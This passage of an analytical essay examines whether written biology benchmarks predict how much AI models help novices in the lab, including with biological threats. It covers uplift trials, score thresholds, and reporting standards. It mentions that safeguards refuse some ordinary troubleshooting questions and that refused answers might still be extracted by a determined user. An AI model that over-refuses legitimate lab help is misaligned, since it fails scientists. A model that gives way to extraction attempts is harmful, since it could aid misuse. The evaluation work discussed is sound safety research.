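Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss much of what makes laboratory work hard. Experts write the questions in technical language, while novices are worse at spotting a poor answer and asking a better question. The popularity of YouTube and the role of somatic tacit knowledge, which written questions don't test, both fit this explanation. OpenAI's later *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks meant to close part of this gap. They use raw data from routine experiments, because images chosen for scientific papers may be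 clearer than the ones scientists see at work. Models are still given the data, so they don't have to decide what to measure.

If novices failed to get useful answers that the models could have given, the benchmarks could measure the models accurately and still be a poor guide to what beginners would achieve with them. A third group of novices could have tested this explanation by doing all the physical work while an experienced biologist typed their questions to the model and passed on its answers without comment. If this group did much better than the novices who typed for themselves, prompting would be the likely obstacle. If it did no better, the problem would be the model's advice or the novices' manual skill.

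The gap to explain may also be smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on its main outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. Since so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. If models had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would therefore have missed the improvement nearly two times in three. It would have missed an odds ratio of 3 about a quarter of the time. In its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

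Participants gained access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in plasmid assembly, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, where better advice would have given 31 more people a workable plan. If those 31 had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the people who already had one, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the plasmids instead of 12. This estimate assumes that both groups were equally good at the bench. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

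Several of these explanations could be true at once. The evidence for bad advice is the most direct, because the transcripts and notebooks record what went wrong. But it covers only one task and does little to explain why so few people in either group produced the virus.

### Smaller studies and robots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with technical help from OpenAI, that had only ten participants. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a plasmid into ordinary laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test then found the protein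 in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without, so one person in each group had passed every step without producing detectable protein.

These numbers are far too small to establish an effect, and staff had helped people who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more useful. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. A question about a written protocol can't reveal the first fault, because the model has no equipment in front of it. Graders usually don't penalise the second fault either, because a long answer takes them very little time to grade.

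The UK's AISI reports that novices in its laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help. It has not published success rates or results for a comparison group, so the finding does not contradict the Active Site trial, in which many participants succeeded at growing cells whether or not they had a model's help.

AISI has also checked a written score against physical work. It grades protocols written by models on a scale from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Researchers then tried selected protocols in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible. This is closer to criterion evidence than anything published with protocol question sets, although it concerns writing protocols rather than troubleshooting them. To validate the scale, AISI would also need to show that protocols with low scores fail, because the scores would be of little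 use if those protocols worked as well as the ones with high scores.

Using a robot removes a beginner's manual skill as a factor in the result. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether a model could write instructions for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA. All three physical runs produced the right DNA, a higher success rate than models achieved in simulation. The researchers suspect that models did not always check their work in the simulation. In the laboratory, people returned each error message to the model until its instructions ran. The simulated score therefore understated what the model could do with that help. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

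By contrast, the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 Nature Communications study that tested AI agents on designing, running and analysing experiments. Agents that did well on questions about the field were not reliably competent in the laboratory. This bears on the claim that a high-scoring model could direct laboratory work, because the agents' shortcomings cannot be attributed to a novice carrying out their instructions.

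Trained scientists report a similar pattern in their own work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. However, much of a scientist's laboratory time is spent waiting for cells to grow, which no answer from a model will speed up.

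### Why an uplift trial does not validate a benchmark

The Active Site trial cannot show whether laboratory success rises with scores on ProtocolQA and the VCT. The models scored well and the novices did badly, but Hong and colleagues varied whether people had models, not how well the models scored. Everyone given models could use the same high-scoring ones, so the trial had no results from lower-scoring models to compare.

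As a comparison, suppose researchers give half of a group of learner drivers an instructor, and all the instructors got top marks in a written exam. The trial can show whether instructors help. To find out whether the exam identifies good instructors, the researchers would also need some instructors with low marks.

Whether a trial finds that models help novices is separate from whether benchmark scores predict which models help. If models scoring 80% on ProtocolQA gave novices no help, while models scoring 95% doubled their success rate, a trial with the weaker models would find no uplift, even though the benchmark would be a good guide to which models help. If every model instead raised success by 20 points, whether it scored 40% or 90%, any trial would find a large uplift, but a model's score would have no bearing on how much it helped.

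The participants' own choice of models can't show which models helped more. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Participants chose their own models and could switch at any time, so someone who was struggling might have tried all three companies' models. Any link between a person's favourite model and their success could reflect the kind of person who prefers that model.

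Comparing the existing trials can't provide a validity estimate either, because the trials differed in more than the model used. The Los Alamos participants used an older model than Active Site's participants and did comparatively well, but they had an easier task and experts available to help when they got stuck.

### A trial that would supply criterion evidence

To test a benchmark, researchers would randomly assign similar beginners to models with different scores and give everyone the same physical task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with this structure, though not in a laboratory. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Comparing two models can show that one is more helpful,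 but not that a particular benchmark explains the difference, because Fable 5 is better at almost everything.

With more models, researchers could estimate how much success rises with each extra benchmark point, using an equation like the one for separating protocol skill from general ability. They would also have to account for other differences between models, such as how clearly they write or whether they request a photograph.

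Because of these quirks, the number of models matters as much as the number of people. Suppose 300 students each attempt a routine PCR, 50 with each of six models, and the models' scores are 30%, 40%, and so on up to 80%. If about half of the students succeed, chance alone will shift each group's success rate by about 7 points. Suppose the models' quirks also shift it by about 7 points. Doubling the number of students to 600 would shrink the margin of error on the estimate by only about 14%, because a model's quirks affect everyone who uses it. Dividing the original 300 students among 12 models, two at each score, would shrink it by the same amount.

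Finding models whose scores differ enough may be difficult. Ellison and colleagues found many uninformative tasks, so scores would vary little in a trial limited to the latest models. Adding older models would widen the range of scores, but it would also increase the differences in general ability.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without a model, to leave room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows the risk of this advice, because hardly anyone completed the core sequence with a model either. A task that about half of people can complete is better for comparing models, and growing cells came close to that. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing a procedure into parts and having everyone attempt each part, even if they failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, participants had to keep cells growing before they could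 try to produce the virus, so only the more successful ones attempted the later task.

Researchers should choose participants who are as alike as possible, or at least measure how they differ. The Active Site results suggest measuring nonverbal reasoning, because scores on a test of it predicted who would succeed at growing cells. Earlier biology experience did not predict success, but hardly anyone in the trial had much of it.

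Such a trial would be expensive, but not obviously more expensive than the benchmarks. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. He proposes running trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that companies use in between, and he says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But each added model needs its own users, and dividing the 77 people who had models among six models would leave about 13 for each. Speed is a harder problem, since four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

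A cheaper study could leave out the novices. Researchers could make 40 harmless experiments fail in known ways, ask models with different benchmark scores for a remedy, and have a skilled technician carry out each suggestion without knowing where it came from. If higher-scoring models proposed more remedies that worked, that would be evidence that the scores reflect how well a model's advice works in a laboratory. The study would not test whether a beginner could have obtained or followed that advice.

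Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend running a few large laboratory trials to find out exactly where models help or mislead people, then writing test items that recreate those moments and that anyone can run on a new model. An item based on the red button, for instance, could show a photograph of a real centrifuge and ask how to start it. Researchers would still need to check the scores on such items in a second trial with new participants, because questions based on one group's mistakes may not fit the next group's.

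## What low and high scores allow one to conclude

AI companies usually have to choose a model's safeguards before a laboratory trial could finish, so they rely heavily on written tests such as protocol benchmarks. A low score on such a test can justify a firmer conclusion than a high one. If a model can't explain a blank gel when given all the facts, it is unlikely to help a student fix her PCR, but even with a correct explanation it might fail to help her for many other reasons.

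### When a low score is reassuring

In his 2024 post on OpenAI's safety tests, Righetti argued that a low score rules out danger only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. A model could fail a harder test and still be able to help a novice, just as a home cook who would fail a pastry chef's exam can still teach a friend to bake bread.

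Righetti examined OpenAI's conclusion that o1-preview could not help novices much in making biological or chemical weapons, because making them takes hands-on skills that a model can't replace. If OpenAI had concluded otherwise, its own rules would have required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI had not finished its laboratory study with Los Alamos, so it cited three multiple-choice tests, including ProtocolQA.

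Righetti thought ProtocolQA was somewhat easier than real laboratory work, partly because it is multiple choice. But o1-preview did not clearly fail it, since its score of 81% roughly matched the experts' score, which OpenAI's report did not mention.

On a test of DNA cloning, a near-final version of o1-preview scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. But each question typically took experts 10 to 60 minutes with specialised software, and a model could fail questions that hard and still help a beginner with simpler work. The same version scored 69% on the Gryphon questions, for which OpenAI gave no expert score. These results were too weak to support OpenAI's reassurance, though they did not show that o1-preview was dangerous.

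### Why a high score is ambiguous

Ho and Berg argued in June 2025 that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk. They called a good score "highly ambiguous", because benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models that are useful at the bench score high on a protocol benchmark, and that 60% of models that are not useful also score high, perhaps because they know the biology but can't explain it to a beginner. A high score then multiplies the odds that a model is useful by 95/60, or about 1.6, while a low score multiplies them by 5/40, or about 0.13.

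If 100 of 200 models were useful, 95 of them and 60 of the other 100 would score high. About 61% of the high scorers would be useful, not much more than the 50% of all models. Only five of the 45 low scorers, or 11%, would be useful.

Evidence about a benchmark's validity would change these multipliers, as the table shows with more invented figures.

| Situation | Useful models that score high | Other models that score high | High score multiplies odds by | Low score multiplies odds by |
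|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Benchmark without shortcuts | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| Many refusals or wrong answer keys | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.2 |

If models answer from memory or from clues in the options, a large share of unhelpful models will probably score high. Writing questions without those shortcuts would make a high score more informative. Refusals and wrong answer keys mainly make a low score less informative, because they cause useful models to score low too. To measure directly what percentage of unhelpful models score high and what percentage of useful models score low, researchers would need criterion evidence, which here means laboratory results showing which models are useful.

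Several high scores are stronger evidence than one only if the tests give separate information. Three independent tests like the one in the starting example would multiply the odds by about 4. If all three mostly measure general ability, passing the second and third adds little evidence.

### The scores in late 2026

OpenAI uses four written tests to decide whether a model reaches its "High" level, meaning that it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For three of the tests, OpenAI sets the threshold near the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the fourth, the Gryphon questions, the threshold is the score of the experts' most common answers. The table gives the results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

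| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, free text | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Gryphon questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" because it counted three of the four results as above the threshold. It started from the hypothesis that laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, are one of the main obstacles for novices. It added that laboratory studies may eventually change the conclusion.

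The 41% score on ProtocolQA is odd, because that test uses well-known protocols with glaring errors and looks like the easiest of the four. If 41% counted as a clear failure, it would outweigh the three high scores under the figures in the starting example, since 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.13 is about 0.5. But a model can score below the 80th percentile and still beat most of the scientists who took the test. By Righetti's standard, this score therefore does not rule out danger, and OpenAI does not use it to do so.

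GPT-6 Astra's result on the Gryphon questions depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The model scores 63%, below the threshold, if refusals count as wrong, and 90%, above the threshold, if they count as right. These scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI is right not to be reassured by the 63% score, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to produce the answer, and a determined user may find a way to get it.

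GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about 61% on the VCT, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That is three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the expert baseline is 21.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor on SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology.

SecureBio also ran VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra each scored about the same on both versions. This suggests that the shortcuts SecureBio removed had contributed little to these models' scores, unless the new version is easier in some other way.

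BenchBench-Protocol is not one of OpenAI's four tests. The top score in Benchling's results is 59.2%, for Claude Opus 5, but the results include no human score or safety threshold to compare it with.

SecureBio words its conclusions more narrowly than OpenAI. It warns that its scores, which exclude refused questions, measure how well the model does on the questions it answers, not how much help users get with safeguards on. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio raised a different concern, that the model might help experts with sophisticated planning. It based that conclusion partly on about 22 hours of conversation between the model and three PhD scientists, which provided evidence that a troubleshooting score could not.

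### What is lost when every model passes

Companies and researchers call a benchmark "saturated" either when models have overtaken the experts or when better models no longer score higher. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in the first sense in its report on Claude 4. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and models had plenty of room to improve. OpenAI suspects that TroubleshootingBench is saturated in the second sense.

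Once models outscore the experts, comparing them with experts reveals little more. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took the VCT, although experts often answered only some of the questions. A later model that scored ten points higher would also outscore every expert.

Flat scores can also hide real progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a single-choice version of the VCT, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio gave both models the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

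The most serious loss is that models rarely get low scores any more. In the last row of the invented figures, a low score would still cut the odds to a fifth, but nearly every model gets a high score, which barely changes the odds. The benchmark may have given a useful warning when the first model passed it, but a company that runs it on the next model learns almost nothing about whether that model needs safeguards.

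OpenAI said in September that it might retire TroubleshootingBench, but the test is still in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one of OpenAI's new tests, Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied, so models can't have memorised them and the answer key doesn't depend on an expert's guess. But predicting a research result is a different skill from fixing a failed experiment, and with 21 results, a single one can change the share of correct predictions by almost five percentage points.

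### Whether to act on a high score

Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for them, though it did not claim to have shown this. OpenAI reasoned the same way about an agent that could use a web browser. OpenAI's *chatgpt agent* states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" of meaningful help but would treat the model as High anyway.

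Ho and Berg do not think the tests provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they largely agree with Anthropic's decision. They argue that the tests cover a decent part of the process and that the results make it plausible that models could help amateurs in this way. Better evidence would have to come from physical studies, but these take time. The models in the Active Site trial, for example, were out of date by the time its results came out, so a company that waited for such a study would get evidence about an older model than the one it had to decide on.

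Sceptics object that a text test can't support a claim about hands-on ability, which requires equipment as well as manual skill. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. No protocol question tests whether someone can get one. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to such laboratories.

A high score does not show that a model can help a beginner at the bench, as the sceptics say, but precautions are justified if the chance of serious help is too large to ignore. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is useful to novices, and that safeguards are justified whenever the chance is above 10%. With the multipliers from the starting example, a high score raises the chance to 28%, and a low score cuts it to 3%. The company should add safeguards after a high score, but it should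 also have added them without running the test, so only a low score would change its decision.

A sceptic who starts with a 2% estimate of the likelihood of serious help would raise it to only about 3% after the same high score, and would still see no need for safeguards. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely serious help was before seeing the score and how burdensome safeguards are, and a protocol score does little to settle either question.

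Safeguards make models less useful to ordinary scientists. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on TroubleshootingBench implies that it refused about 15% of the questions, and it might also refuse a student who asks for help with a failed experiment.

### What the STREAM standard asks companies to disclose

If companies keep safeguards whenever they can't rule out danger, outsiders need to know what evidence would rule it out. Righetti later helped write a reporting standard under which companies should state this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how companies should report chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

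For a protocol benchmark, a company would publish the number of questions, the answer format, an example question with its answer, and how it checked the answer key. If a model graded the answers, the company would state whether it had compared the grades with those of people or other models. It would also name the exact model version, list the active safeguards, describe the prompts, and give the margin of error. If it compared the model with people, it would describe who they were and how their test differed from the model's.

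STREAM also asks companies to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model's score below 60% would be strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be minor evidence that it has the ability, and the company would have to test further. Righetti describes the same asymmetry, as do Ho and Berg.

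Reed and colleagues compared the standard with three company reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed. None included an example question, a full account of how the company got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, they note that the human scores on the VCT came from the multiple-response version and the model's from the easier single-choice version, so that comparison favors the model.

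OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives thresholds for all four tests and describes the scientists behind several of them. It also lists laboratory studies as evidence that could change the High rating, but it doesn't specify what result would change it. OpenAI could, for example, announce that it would reconsider the rating if a large trial showed that access to a model raised beginners' success at a routine task by less than five percentage points. Reed and colleagues stress that such a statement need not be binding, since a company may have good reasons to revise it.

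STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company can comply fully while using a poor test. It asks companies to explain briefly why the test is a suitable measure and to note any major differences between the test and real-world ability. In the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, the reason is that expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. A company could earn full marks for that answer without any evidence that its benchmark predicts success in a laboratory.
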